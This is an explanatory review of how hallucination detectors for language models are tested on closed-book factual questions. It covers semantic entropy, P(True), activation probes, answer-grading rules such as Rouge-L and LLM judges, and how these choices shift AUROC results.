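# Closed-book factual question answering as a test of hallucination detectors: the effect of question type and model size

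## What closed-book question answering is and why hallucination is studied with it

In closed-book question answering, a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next) answers a factual question without consulting any documents. For example, when asked "What is the function of the stard10 protein?", LLaMA 2 Chat 70B gave the plausible-sounding but wrong answer that the protein is a negative regulator of the mTOR pathway, a signalling route in cells. The reference answer, which comes with the question and counts as correct, is that STARD10 is a lipid transfer protein.

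Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* to show how a program might catch such an error without seeing the reference. They asked the model the same question several more times. In one new answer the protein regulated the cell's internal skeleton, in another it inhibited an enzyme in meiosis, and in a third, which was somewhat closer to the reference, it was involved in breaking down lipids in the liver. Such variation suggests that the model has no settled answer. A hallucination detector turns a sign like this into a number that should be higher when the answer is wrong. Closed-book questions are a common way to test detectors.

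The name "closed-book question answering" comes from *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020), which compares the model to a student who must memorise everything before the exam. The paper contrasts this task with two older ones. In reading comprehension, the model receives a passage that contains the answer. In the usual form of open-domain question answering, the system can search a large collection of text but is not told where the answer is. Both are open-book, since the model has something to read. Retrieval-augmented generation is a form of the second, in which a search step selects documents and places them in the model's prompt. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) describes a simple version, where a search program finds one Wikipedia paragraph and the researchers join it to the question.

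In closed-book question answering, the model cannot consult documents, but it can have other kinds of help. Roberts and colleagues trained their models further on questions and answers from each question set before testing them. Later studies mostly skip that training and put a few worked examples about other facts in the prompt. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2025) used two such examples, chiefly to keep the answers short. Either way, the fact has to come from the model's parameters, the numbers set during training.

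### Hallucination, confabulation and confident error

Early research on generated text mostly used "hallucination" for output that was unfaithful to a source document. A closed-book question has no source document, so here the word means a fluent answer that is false. In practice, it means any answer that the marking procedure counts as wrong. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) explicitly defines a hallucination as any answer that differs from the one in the question set. This rule is convenient, but it depends on the quality of the reference answers, since a true answer missing from them also counts as a hallucination.

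Farquhar and colleagues define a confabulation more narrowly, as a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts the program's random choices. Their example is a question about a cancer drug, "What is the target of Sotorasib?" Given identical instructions, the model sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. The two names differ by one letter and refer to different mutant forms of a protein. A reader who saw only the second answer would have little reason to doubt it.

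A confident error is a wrong answer that the model gives consistently or with high probability. For example, a model may repeat a popular misconception from its training text in every sample. Farquhar and colleagues do not claim that their method detects such consistent errors. They also exclude false answers that a model gives in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. They think all three have different causes from confabulation, and that grouping them with it under one word is unhelpful.

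They claim only that the method detects confabulations, but their experiments counted every answer that failed to match the reference as an error to be caught, including confident errors. They therefore describe their results as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations, which seems fair. As a measure of how well it catches false answers of any kind, the figures need no upward adjustment.

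Researchers do not agree on these terms. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) uses "confabulation" in nearly the opposite sense to the 2024 paper, for an error that persists through every rewording of the question and every sampling setting tried. It also reserves "hallucination" for wrong answers that express no doubt, so "I am not sure, but maybe" followed by a false answer does not count. It audited text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major venues from 2021 to 2025, and found that only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Two papers that report "hallucination detection" may therefore be measuring different things.

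### Why the setting suits the problem

The most practical reason to study hallucination with closed-book questions is that their short answers are easier to mark automatically. Simhi and colleagues chose them for this reason. A study usually has to decide whether each of thousands of answers is wrong, and a paragraph is much harder to mark than a short answer because it may contain a dozen claims, some true and some false.

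The closed-book setting also narrows down where an error can come from, because the prompt contains no retrieved documents. When a prompt does contain them, a wrong answer may come from the search step. *When Not to Trust Language Models* gives an example in which GPT-3 was asked who directed the film *Black*. It correctly named Sanjay Leela Bhansali when it had no documents, but answered "Noel Black" when its prompt included a retrieved passage about the director Noel Black. An uncertainty score, which a detector computes from the model's own probabilities, samples or judgement, would be hard to interpret in the second case, since the model may just be following the passage.

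Even without documents to draw on, a model can answer correctly by guessing. *When Not to Trust Language Models* reports that models can guess some kinds of fact, such as a person's nationality, from surface clues in the name. Models also tend to give the most common answer where few answers are possible, such as "red" for a question about a colour. Fastowski and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they say that the closed-book setting ensures that any correct answer reflects knowledge stored in the parameters.

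Short answers also limit the computation needed, which matters because many detectors need several answers to each question. For each of five models, Fastowski and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each of three question sets and ran every question ten times at each of ten randomness settings, for a total of 1.5 million answers. They capped each answer at five tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so the whole experiment needed at most 7.5 million tokens of output. With answers of several hundred tokens, the same design would need around a hundred times as much output, and the answers would be far harder to compare.

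Finally, testing an error detector requires enough errors to detect. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the passages that accompany their question sets because recent models given the passages were right too often for a meaningful study of confabulations. They tested on 400 questions from each set, so a model that got 5% of them wrong would have supplied only 20 wrong answers for judging a detector. More recent work supports the premise that passages raise accuracy. In *NanoKnow* (2026), every version of a model family called nanochat improved sharply when its prompt included a passage with the answer, even though the passages came from the models' own training data.

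Models answering without documents used to make many errors. The best scores Roberts and colleagues reported in 2020 were about 35% correct on Natural Questions, a collection of search queries, and about 52% on the TriviaQA development questions. Models have improved a great deal since, and *HalluLens* (2025) calls both sets saturated, meaning that they no longer challenge strong models. To get enough errors to study, researchers therefore have to pair a model with questions that are hard enough for it. Because they choose the pairing, the resulting error rate is a poor guide to how often the model is wrong in ordinary use.

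### Where the questions come from

Most of the question sets in detector studies began as tests of reading, with documents attached. They include *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) and *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018). To use these sets closed-book, researchers drop the documents and keep the questions and reference answers. *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (Lee, Chang and Toutanova, 2019) made the open version of Natural Questions, which later papers call NQ-Open, by discarding the documents and keeping only the questions with short answers. *When Not to Trust Language Models*, by contrast, introduced PopQA to measure what models have memorised, including facts about obscure people and works.

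| Question set | Origin of the questions | Form of the answer | Example and reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 14 trivia and quiz-league websites | Mostly the title of a Wikipedia article; sometimes a number or free phrase | Who wrote the novel *The Eagle Has Landed*? Jack Higgins |
| NQ-Open | Queries to Google Search | At most five tokens | What does the zip in zip code stand for? Zone Improvement Plan |
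| SQuAD | Paid online workers reading one Wikipedia paragraph | A stretch of text from that paragraph | What causes precipitation to fall? Gravity |
| HotpotQA | Paid online workers reading two Wikipedia paragraphs | A stretch of text, or yes or no | Which earlier band did the Mother Love Bone member who died just before "Apple" came out belong to? (reworded) Malfunkshun |
| PopQA | Templates filled with facts from the database Wikidata, covering 16 kinds of relationship | Any entity that Wikidata lists for the fact | In what city was Zijah Sokolović born? Sarajevo |

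BioASQ and SimpleQA also appear often. BioASQ supplies life-sciences questions, like the one about STARD10, from an annual challenge of the same name; Farquhar and colleagues used the 2023 edition. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) built SimpleQA in response to the shortage of errors and described it in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. They collected its 4,326 questions adversarially against GPT-4, so that they would be difficult, and required each to have a single, indisputable answer. They marked responses as correct, incorrect or not attempted. According to *HalluLens*, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading models of 2024, each got fewer than 40% of the questions right.

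Where a question comes from affects what a wrong answer to it means. Lee and colleagues point out that people who type a query into a search engine do not yet know the answer, whereas the people who wrote the TriviaQA and SQuAD questions did, and often left hints in the wording. Some SQuAD questions are also unclear without the passage they were written about. For example, "What Shakespeare scholar is currently on the faculty?" is easy to answer from the passage, but without it there is no way to tell which faculty is meant, and no amount of stored knowledge would help. If a model names a scholar anyway, its answer will almost certainly be marked as a hallucination, although the question is mostly at fault.

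### The assumption behind the test, and its steps

Detectors that use a model's uncertainty assume that when the model lacks the knowledge to answer a question, its answers will vary or have low probability. At each step in producing text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program then picks one, usually with some randomness. If the model has learned a fact firmly, most of the probability should fall on one answer, and repeated runs should agree. Otherwise, the probability should spread over several plausible answers, and the runs should differ. Simhi and colleagues describe the link between missing knowledge and low certainty as an intuition, and nothing in the way models learn guarantees it.

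Detectors that treat variation among sampled answers as a sign of ignorance can miss confident errors, because the model gives the same wrong answer each time. They can also flag harmless variation. When Farquhar and colleagues asked when BSkyB's digital service was launched, some samples gave the full date in 1998 and others gave only the year, and their method treated the difference as a sign of confabulation. Simhi and colleagues also found questions that a model answered correctly and consistently under a direct prompt but got wrong, in some cases with high certainty, under a differently worded prompt with the same meaning. Lack of knowledge cannot fully explain those errors.

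Some studies build the assumption into their data. Fastowski and colleagues filtered out cases in which the model was confidently wrong, to imitate a model whose confidence matches its accuracy. This was reasonable because they were measuring how stable correct answers are, but a sample selected this way cannot show whether confidence matches accuracy.

A detector test that keeps such cases roughly follows these steps, with details taken from the main closed-book experiments by Farquhar and colleagues.

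1. The researchers choose a question set, remove any passages and draw a sample. Here it was 400 test questions from each set, plus 400 training questions for the detectors that have to learn from marked examples.
2. They put each question to the model and record one main answer. They set the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of tokens, to a low 0.1, so that this answer is close to the model's most probable one.
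3. They collect the evidence that the detector needs. For semantic entropy, the method they were proposing, this meant ten further answers at the higher temperature of 1. Other detectors use the model's internal activations, or its own judgement of whether the answer is true.
4. The detector computes a score for each question. Semantic entropy is high when the sampled answers fall into several groups with different meanings. The detector does not see the reference answers to the test questions.
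5. Separately, a person or a program marks the main answer against the reference. In these experiments GPT-4 did the marking, by judging whether the two answers meant the same thing.
6. The researchers compare scores with marks. They check how reliably wrong answers receive higher scores than correct ones, and how accurate the model becomes if it declines to answer the questions with the highest scores.

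## Turning a model's answers into an uncertainty score

The uncertainty scores a researcher can compute depend on how much of the model they can inspect. Many commercial services return only text, while anyone who runs a model with public parameters can inspect all of it. Researchers usually compare scores by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

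### The probability of a single answer

The cheapest score needs only the main answer. Multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the question and the tokens before it, gives the probability of the whole answer. The product shrinks with every added token, so long answers look improbable whatever they contain. To correct for this, researchers take the logarithm of each token's probability, average the logarithms and reverse the sign:

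mean negative log-probability = −(1/N) Σ ln p(sᵢ | x, s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the question, sᵢ is the answer's i-th token and N is the number of tokens. For a three-token answer with token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and the score is 0.34. If all three probabilities were 0.99, the score would be 0.01.

Averaging over tokens can hide the model's uncertainty about one token when it is confident about the rest. In "The target of Sotorasib is KRAS G12D", the uncertainty may be almost entirely about the last letter, and the predictable words before it lower the score. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, also tested the lowest token probability in the answer, which avoids this problem. It did very well on NQ-Open but poorly on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Farquhar and colleagues, who average in this way, acknowledge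 that the practice has some empirical success but little theoretical justification.

### Entropy over strings and over meanings

The probability of one answer gives little information about the alternatives. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over all the answers it might give:

H(x) = −Σ P(s | x) ln P(s | x)

The sum runs over every possible answer string s. The entropy is zero when one string has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. Nobody can list every string, so researchers sample some answers, often ten, and average their negative log-probabilities to estimate the entropy.

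This plain entropy wrongly counts different wordings of the same answer as different answers. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) illustrates this with a question about the capital of France. Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The entropy over strings is 0.35 + 0.37 + 0.23, or about 0.94. A model that answered "Paris", "Rome" and "London" with the same three probabilities would also score 0.94, although it would be far less sure of the capital. Semantic entropy is the entropy computed after merging answers that mean the same thing. Merging "Paris" and "It's Paris" leaves the first model with two meanings, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and lowers its entropy to 0.33. The second model's answers all differ in meaning, so its entropy stays at 0.94.

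For real answers someone has to decide which ones share a meaning. Farquhar and colleagues proceeded as follows.

1. They sampled ten answers, restricting each choice of token to the most probable candidates (at most 50, covering 90% of the probability).
2. They grouped the answers with the help of a second model, GPT-3.5. The first answer starts a group. The program compares each later answer with the first member of every existing group, and adds it to a group if each of the two answers entails (logically implies) the other. An answer that matches no group starts a new one. The second model also receives the question, because "Paris" on its own implies nothing, whereas "Paris" as a reply to the question implies that the capital of France is Paris.
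3. They summed the probabilities of the answers in each group c, and rescaled the sums so that they added up to 1. This gives P(c | x), the estimated probability of each meaning.
4. They computed the entropy over groups, SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) ln P(c | x).

Sampling the answers takes most of the time. Ten answers form 45 pairs, but comparing each answer only with the first member of each group avoids many of these comparisons, because there are usually few groups. With OPT 30B, an older model, Kuhn and colleagues found an average of 1.9 groups for TriviaQA questions that the model answered correctly and 3.9 for those it got wrong. In *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured an average of 11.7 seconds per question for semantic entropy, compared with about 9.5 for generating the answers alone.

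When a service does not return token probabilities, a researcher can use discrete semantic entropy, which replaces each group's probability with its share of the samples. If ten answers fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1, the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23, or about 0.90 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The score for ten answers ranges from 0, when they all have the same meaning, to ln 10, or 2.30, when each has a different meaning. The simplification seems to affect detection performance very little. Wang and colleagues compared the two forms with three models on four question sets, and for each model the average AUROCs differed by less than 0.003.

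Either form scores the question rather than a particular answer to it. In the example with groups of 6, 3 and 1, the score is 0.90 whether the main answer shares its meaning with six samples or only one. A user who sees only the main answer might reasonably want different scores for the two cases. The exact match rate, another score in Bouchard and Chauhan's collection, distinguishes them because it is the share of samples identical to the main answer.

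### Where grouping goes wrong

Requiring entailment in both directions is strict and can separate short factual answers that are compatible. In the BSkyB example, the full date of 1 October 1998 implies the year, but the year does not imply the full date, so the program put them in separate groups. Farquhar and colleagues list two samples with the full date and one with the year. For these three alone, discrete semantic entropy would be 0.64 nats, instead of 0 if they were grouped together. Plain entropy happened to classify this case correctly.

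A looser rule has its own problems. In a separate experiment on biographies, Farquhar and colleagues grouped two answers if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. This rule would merge the BSkyB answers. But if a bare "1998" started the group and the program compared later answers only with it, two conflicting dates in 1998 could both join. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in the strict rule, because errors by the grouping model can make the groups depend on the order of the answers, though they rarely saw this cause trouble.

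Questions with several correct answers cause a different failure. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, found that on NQ-Open the method can split different valid answers into separate groups, which makes a model that knows several of them look uncertain. A better grouping model would not fix this, because the answers have different meanings.

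The grouping model also makes clear mistakes. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa, a small model trained to recognise entailment, and found it was right on 92.7% of 300 hand-labelled TriviaQA examples. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a supplied passage, its accuracy dropped to 61% when they raised the sampling temperature to 1.5, because many of the answers were nonsense.

Such errors affect the final result. *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) kept the entropy formula and changed only the grouping step. The new step first merges identical answers and close matches, then checks entailment, and finally revisits borderline pairs. On 500 TriviaQA questions, AUROC rose from 0.828 to 0.870 for Llama3-8B and from 0.817 to 0.833 for Qwen3-14B.

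Some researchers group answers without using entailment. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) turns each answer into a vector and groups answers whose vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.75. The method works across languages, which was the study's focus, but similar vectors do not guarantee the same meaning. For example, it could easily group KRAS G12C with KRAS G12D, which are different mutations. Kernel Language Entropy, one of the comparison methods described in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026), uses degrees of similarity instead of fixed groups.

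### Wording, self-judgement and activations

Lexical agreement needs no grouping model. Kuhn and colleagues computed it by taking every pair among the M sampled answers, measuring how much wording the two share, and averaging:

agreement = (2 / (M(M − 1))) Σ sim(sᵢ, sⱼ), summed over all pairs

Rouge-L measures the similarity of two answers by the longest sequence of words they have in common. Low similarity indicates uncertainty, so the sign has to be reversed to give an uncertainty score. Rouge-L can miss that two answers mean the same thing, since "Edison" and "the inventor of the phonograph" share no words. Semantic entropy was meant to fix this weakness. Counting the distinct meanings among the answers is nearly as simple as using Rouge-L and works surprisingly well. In the OPT 30B experiment on TriviaQA, the count alone reached an AUROC of 0.79, against 0.83 for semantic entropy.

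P(True) uses a model to assess its own answers. The researcher samples several answers to a question, lists them in a new prompt as brainstormed ideas, adds the answer under test, and asks the model whether that answer is true or false. The uncertainty score is 1 − P(True), where P(True) is the probability that the model assigns to "True". In the standard example, the question is who was the third president of the United States. The list contains Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each, and the answer under test is "James Monroe". The prompt normally begins with other questions and their correct verdicts, so the method needs some marked answers but no further training. Farquhar and colleagues used up to 20 of these examples. For GPT-4, which did not return probabilities at the time, they ran the prompt ten times and used the share of "yes" replies.

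A researcher can also ask the model to state its confidence. In Bouchard and Chauhan's version, the model sees the question and its proposed answer in a fresh conversation and must reply "Correct", "Incorrect" or "I am not sure", which count as confidence of 1, 0 and 0.5. Many answers tie because there are only three possible values. They tested this method with GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, and scores computed from token probabilities or repeated samples generally did better. On NQ-Open, Gemini answered 28% of the questions correctly. Among the answers that the best sampling score rated above 0.6, 63% were correct, whereas filtering by the model's verdict on its own answers made almost no difference to accuracy. Both models were old by 2025, and Bouchard and Chauhan say that newer ones may be better at judging answers.

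A probe skips the model's words and uses its activations, the numbers it computes internally while answering. Farquhar and colleagues took the final activation vector h and trained a logistic regression to predict whether the answer was correct:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The weights w and the constant b come from marked training answers, and the uncertainty score is 1 − P(correct). Once trained, the probe takes very little compute, but it may fail on questions unlike those it was trained on.

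Activations can also provide an uncertainty score without any training. Wang and colleagues collected one activation vector from each of ten sampled answers and computed the effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which the vectors point. This method needs no grouping step. Its average AUROC was higher than semantic entropy's for each of their three models, but only by about 0.005 or less.

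| Score | What the researcher needs | Cost beyond the main answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean negative log-probability | Token probabilities | Almost none |
| Plain entropy | Token probabilities | About ten more answers |
| Semantic entropy | Token probabilities and a grouping model | About ten more answers and the comparisons between them |
| Discrete semantic entropy | Text and a grouping model | About ten more answers and the comparisons between them |
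| Lexical agreement | Text | About ten more answers |
| P(True) | The probability of one token, and usually some marked examples | Several more answers and one long prompt |
| Stated confidence | Text | One short prompt |
| Probe | Activations and marked training answers | Almost none after training |

### The 2024 comparison and later results

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 400 test questions from each of TriviaQA, SQuAD, BioASQ, NQ-Open and SVAMP. They used six models: LLaMA 2 Chat at 7B, 13B and 70B, Falcon Instruct at 7B and 40B, and Mistral Instruct at 7B. Averaged over the 30 pairings of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for plain entropy and 0.687 for the probe. SVAMP consists of elementary maths word problems, so a fifth of the pairings test arithmetic rather than memory for facts.

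The lead of 0.10 over plain entropy is probably due partly to the prompt, which specified "a single brief but complete sentence". The answers averaged 96 characters. A sentence can be worded in many ways, and plain entropy counts this variation as uncertainty. When Kuhn and colleagues prompted OPT 30B for short TriviaQA answers, semantic entropy reached 0.828 and length-averaged plain entropy 0.802. The comparison is loose because the models and questions differ, but merging paraphrases plausibly helps less when there are fewer of them.

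Semantic entropy's lead over P(True) in the 2024 averages has not held up everywhere, so those averages should not be read as a lasting ranking of methods. On TriviaQA with Llama3-8B, Tong and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.864 for P(True), against 0.828 for semantic entropy with the usual grouping. With Qwen3-14B, the figures were 0.849 and 0.817. On SQuAD without passages, P(True) did better than semantic entropy with Qwen3-14B but worse with Llama3-8B. The improved grouping step raised semantic entropy to 0.870 for Llama3-8B on TriviaQA, slightly above P(True), so in that case the better method depended on how the answers were grouped.

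### What a tester has to fix and report

The first things to consider are the prompt and the answer length it asks for, because they determine how much the samples differ in wording but not in meaning. For P(True), the number of worked examples also matters. Kuhn and colleagues could fit only ten into their prompts, half as many as the work that introduced the method, and they used smaller models. These differences may partly explain their poor results for P(True).

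Temperature changes what the score measures. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose "Paris", "Rome" and "London" were single tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Sampling at temperature 0.5 would change these to about 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02, and the entropy would drop from 0.94 to 0.77 even though the model was the same. Consistent with this, Simhi and colleagues found more confident errors at temperature 0.5 than at 1 when they measured certainty by semantic entropy.

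Researchers disagree about the best sampling temperature. Kuhn and colleagues found that 0.5 worked best, while Farquhar and colleagues used 1 and did not find the method particularly sensitive to the details of sampling. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) tried five temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2 and found that higher temperatures gave more varied answers but no consistent gain in AUROC, and that the best value depended on the question set. Extreme temperatures lower AUROC. For Mistral 7B, Wang and colleagues report an average AUROC of about 0.78 for the best version of effective rank at temperatures of 0.5 and 1, but 0.68 at 0.1 and 0.64 at 2. These drops are many times larger than the advantage of effective rank over semantic entropy.

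According to *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025), common software and commercial interfaces typically return probabilities computed at temperature 1, whatever temperature was used to generate the tokens. A tester who samples answers at temperature 0.5 and weights them by the returned probabilities therefore mixes two distributions by mistake.

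Ten samples are customary, but that is few for estimating an entropy. A meaning with a probability of 5% has about a 60% chance of not appearing among ten answers. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) and *SENECA* (2026) find that discrete semantic entropy comes out too low with small samples, and both propose corrected estimators. The error is probably largest where the model spreads its probability over many rare answers, and such uneven errors can affect AUROC, whereas an equal error on every question would not. Kuhn and colleagues tried up to 20 samples on CoQA and saw no significant gain beyond ten, but when Wang and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B on SQuAD, going from ten samples to 20 raised the AUROC of discrete semantic entropy from 0.717 to 0.759.

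Papers also calculate semantic entropy differently, so a tester should report the formula along with the grouping model and its threshold. The 2023 paper by Kuhn and colleagues estimated the entropy by averaging −ln P(c | x) over the groups found, with each group counting equally. For the merged Paris example, this gives 1.20 instead of 0.33. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detectors, weights answers by their probabilities. When the probabilities are missing, it weights answers equally, which gives the discrete form of the score. Li and colleagues use logarithms to base 2, so groups of 6, 3 and 1 score 1.30 bits instead of 0.90 nats. The change of unit does not affect AUROC, but a threshold tuned in one unit would be wrong in the other.

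Papers need to state whether a higher score means more or less uncertainty. Tong and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.172 for token-level entropy on TriviaQA with Llama3-8B, far below the 0.5 expected by chance. Reversing the sign of that score would give 0.828, the same figure they report for semantic entropy with the usual grouping.

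## Deciding which answers are wrong and scoring the detector

A detector's AUROC compares its scores for answers marked wrong with its scores for answers marked correct. Changing how answers are marked can therefore change the AUROC, even if the answers and the uncertainty scores stay the same. Researchers mark short answers in four main ways.

- Exact match accepts an answer only if it is identical to a reference answer, usually ignoring capital letters, punctuation and articles.
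- Word overlap accepts an answer that shares enough words with the reference. Wang and colleagues required a Rouge-L score of at least 0.5.
- Embedding similarity turns both texts into vectors and accepts the answer if the vectors are close. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RePPL*, counted any answer with a similarity below 0.9 as a hallucination.
- A second language model can act as judge. It receives the question, the reference and the answer, and decides whether the answer is correct. Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, used GPT-5 mini.

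Suppose the question is who lost the Battle of Waterloo, the only reference answer is "Napoleon", and the model answers "Napoleon I". Exact match marks this wrong. Rouge-L usually combines precision P, the share of the answer's words that match the reference, with recall R, the share of the reference's words that match the answer, as 2PR/(P + R). Here P is 0.5 and R is 1, so the answer scores 0.67 and passes at two common thresholds, 0.5 and 0.3. "It was Emperor Napoleon I" scores 0.33 and passes only at 0.3. "Napoleon III", a different emperor, scores 0.67 and passes at both. A judge that compares meanings should accept the first two answers and reject the third. With embedding similarity, the result depends on the model that produces the vectors.

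With a one-word reference, a correct answer of n words gets a Rouge-L score of 2/(n + 1). It fails a threshold of 0.5 once it reaches four words, and a threshold of 0.3 once it reaches six. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski et al., 2025) found that this length penalty was Rouge-L's most frequent error. In one example, a twelve-word sentence that correctly dates *Pride and Prejudice* to 1813 scores about 0.15 against the reference "1813". In an example of the opposite error, the wrong answer "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the correct "24 episodes".

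### Comparing the rules with human marks

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, had four people mark each of 450 answers and compared their marks with those of several automatic rules. A prompted language model and AlignScore, a model trained specifically to compare two texts, agreed best with people. The next best rule required only a Rouge-L recall of 1, so it accepted any answer that contained all the reference's words in order. It doesn't penalize long answers, but a model could exploit it by listing several candidate answers. The usual Rouge-L score and embedding similarity were very sensitive to the threshold, and the best threshold varied between question sets.

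Janiak and colleagues asked three people to mark 200 answers that Mistral 7B had given to NQ-Open questions. People agreed that 40% of the answers Rouge-L marked wrong were wrong, compared with 74% of those marked wrong by the judge, GPT-4o mini. These figures probably make both rules look worse than they are on ordinary answers, because the researchers selected cases where the two disagreed. They describe the sample in one place as consisting of such cases, but it must also have included answers on which the rules agreed, because both rules caught 95.7% of the answers that people considered wrong.

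A judge that relies on an incomplete reference list will mark some true answers wrong. To reduce these errors, Fujikawa and Sato had GPT-5 mini reconsider each answer it had marked wrong, this time using only its own knowledge, and discarded those it now considered correct. They report 95.3% agreement with human marks on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The second check probably removes many unfair marks, but it also removes disputed answers, so a detector may face an easier task in this test than in use. Answers first marked correct are not rechecked. Santilli and colleagues warn against using the same model as judge and as part of the detector, because the two may then make the same mistakes.

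### How the marking rule changes detector results

Janiak and colleagues marked the same answers twice, once with Rouge-L at a threshold of 0.3 and once with a judge. When they prompted Mistral 7B without worked examples, its accuracy on TriviaQA was 29.0% by Rouge-L and 64.8% by the judge. With five worked examples in the prompt, which encourage short answers, it scored 53.8% and 69.7%. Llama 3.1 8B with the same examples scored 63.7% and 69.4%. The gap between the two marking methods therefore depends heavily on how the model phrases its answers.

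Detector scores moved too. These are the AUROCs for Mistral 7B on NQ-Open without worked examples:

| Uncertainty score | Marked by Rouge-L | Marked by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| A version of effective rank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore (spread of activations across samples) | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity (same ranking as mean negative log-probability) | 0.852 | 0.584 |
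| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-averaged plain entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |

Semantic entropy ranks fifth in the first column and first in the second. Janiak and colleagues report the fall for perplexity as 45.9%, but they divide the difference by the lower score. Relative to the original 0.852, the fall is 31%. Perplexity is also an extreme case, since only the AUROC of answer length fell further in their comparison. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUROC of semantic entropy over three question sets rose only from 0.751 to 0.760. Still, the shifts are large enough to matter for close comparisons. A different rule could easily reverse the tiny lead of effective rank over semantic entropy that Wang and colleagues found with Rouge-L.

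The first row of the table shows the main cause. Rouge-L tends to mark long answers wrong, so a detector that flags long answers agrees with it, and the test counts this as successful detection. Janiak and colleagues showed this by repeating sentences in the model's outputs without adding information. On NQ-Open, the AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.964 after four repetitions.

Santilli and colleagues explain when marking errors are harmful. If the errors are unrelated to a detector's scores, they pull every AUROC towards 0.5 but do not favour any detector. To see why, suppose that a share a of the answers marked correct are really wrong, and a share b of those marked wrong are really correct. If the errors are random with respect to the scores, then

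measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

With a and b both at 0.1, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74 and a true 0.70 becomes 0.66, so the order of the detectors stays the same. When the marking rule and a detector both depend on answer length, the errors are no longer random and favor some detectors over others. Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty scores with seven marking rules, four models and four question sets, and found that the ranking changed with the rule. Answer length did well under word overlap and embedding similarity but came last under the two model-based rules.

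Answer length does help detect hallucinations. In the tests by Janiak and colleagues with worked examples, the average length of ten sampled answers had a mean AUROC of 0.721 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.713 for Mistral 7B, even when the judge marked the answers. Semantic entropy, which also needs a grouping model, scored only slightly higher, at 0.773 and 0.732. A test of a new detector should therefore include length as a baseline. However, part of length's success may come from refusals, which the study counted as hallucinations and which tend to be longer than a name or a date.

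### Refusals

A model that answers "I don't have enough information to answer this question" makes no false claim about the subject. Exact match and word overlap still mark the reply wrong because it does not contain the reference answer. Janiak and colleagues used a judge with a separate category for refusals, but merged that category with the wrong answers before computing AUROC.

With worked examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B refused 692 of 3,610 NQ-Open questions and 924 of 4,150 SQuAD questions. These refusals made up about 27% of the answers counted as hallucinations in each set. The judge marked 29.2% of all NQ-Open answers correct, or about 36% when refusals are excluded. Without the examples, the model refused only 139 NQ-Open questions and its accuracy was 43.2%, so changing the prompt can change the error rate partly by changing how often the model refuses.

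Counting refusals as errors can raise or lower AUROC without any change in how well the detector finds false answers. The overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for each type of error, weighted by the number of errors of that type. Suppose a detector separates false answers from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.80, and 27% of the "errors" are refusals. If the model refuses in every sample, all the samples have the same meaning, so semantic entropy is near zero and the refusals look more certain than most correct answers. If the AUROC for refusals against correct answers is 0.20, the overall AUROC falls to 0.64. If the model refuses in only some samples, the entropy is high, and an AUROC of 0.95 for refusals would raise the overall AUROC to 0.84.

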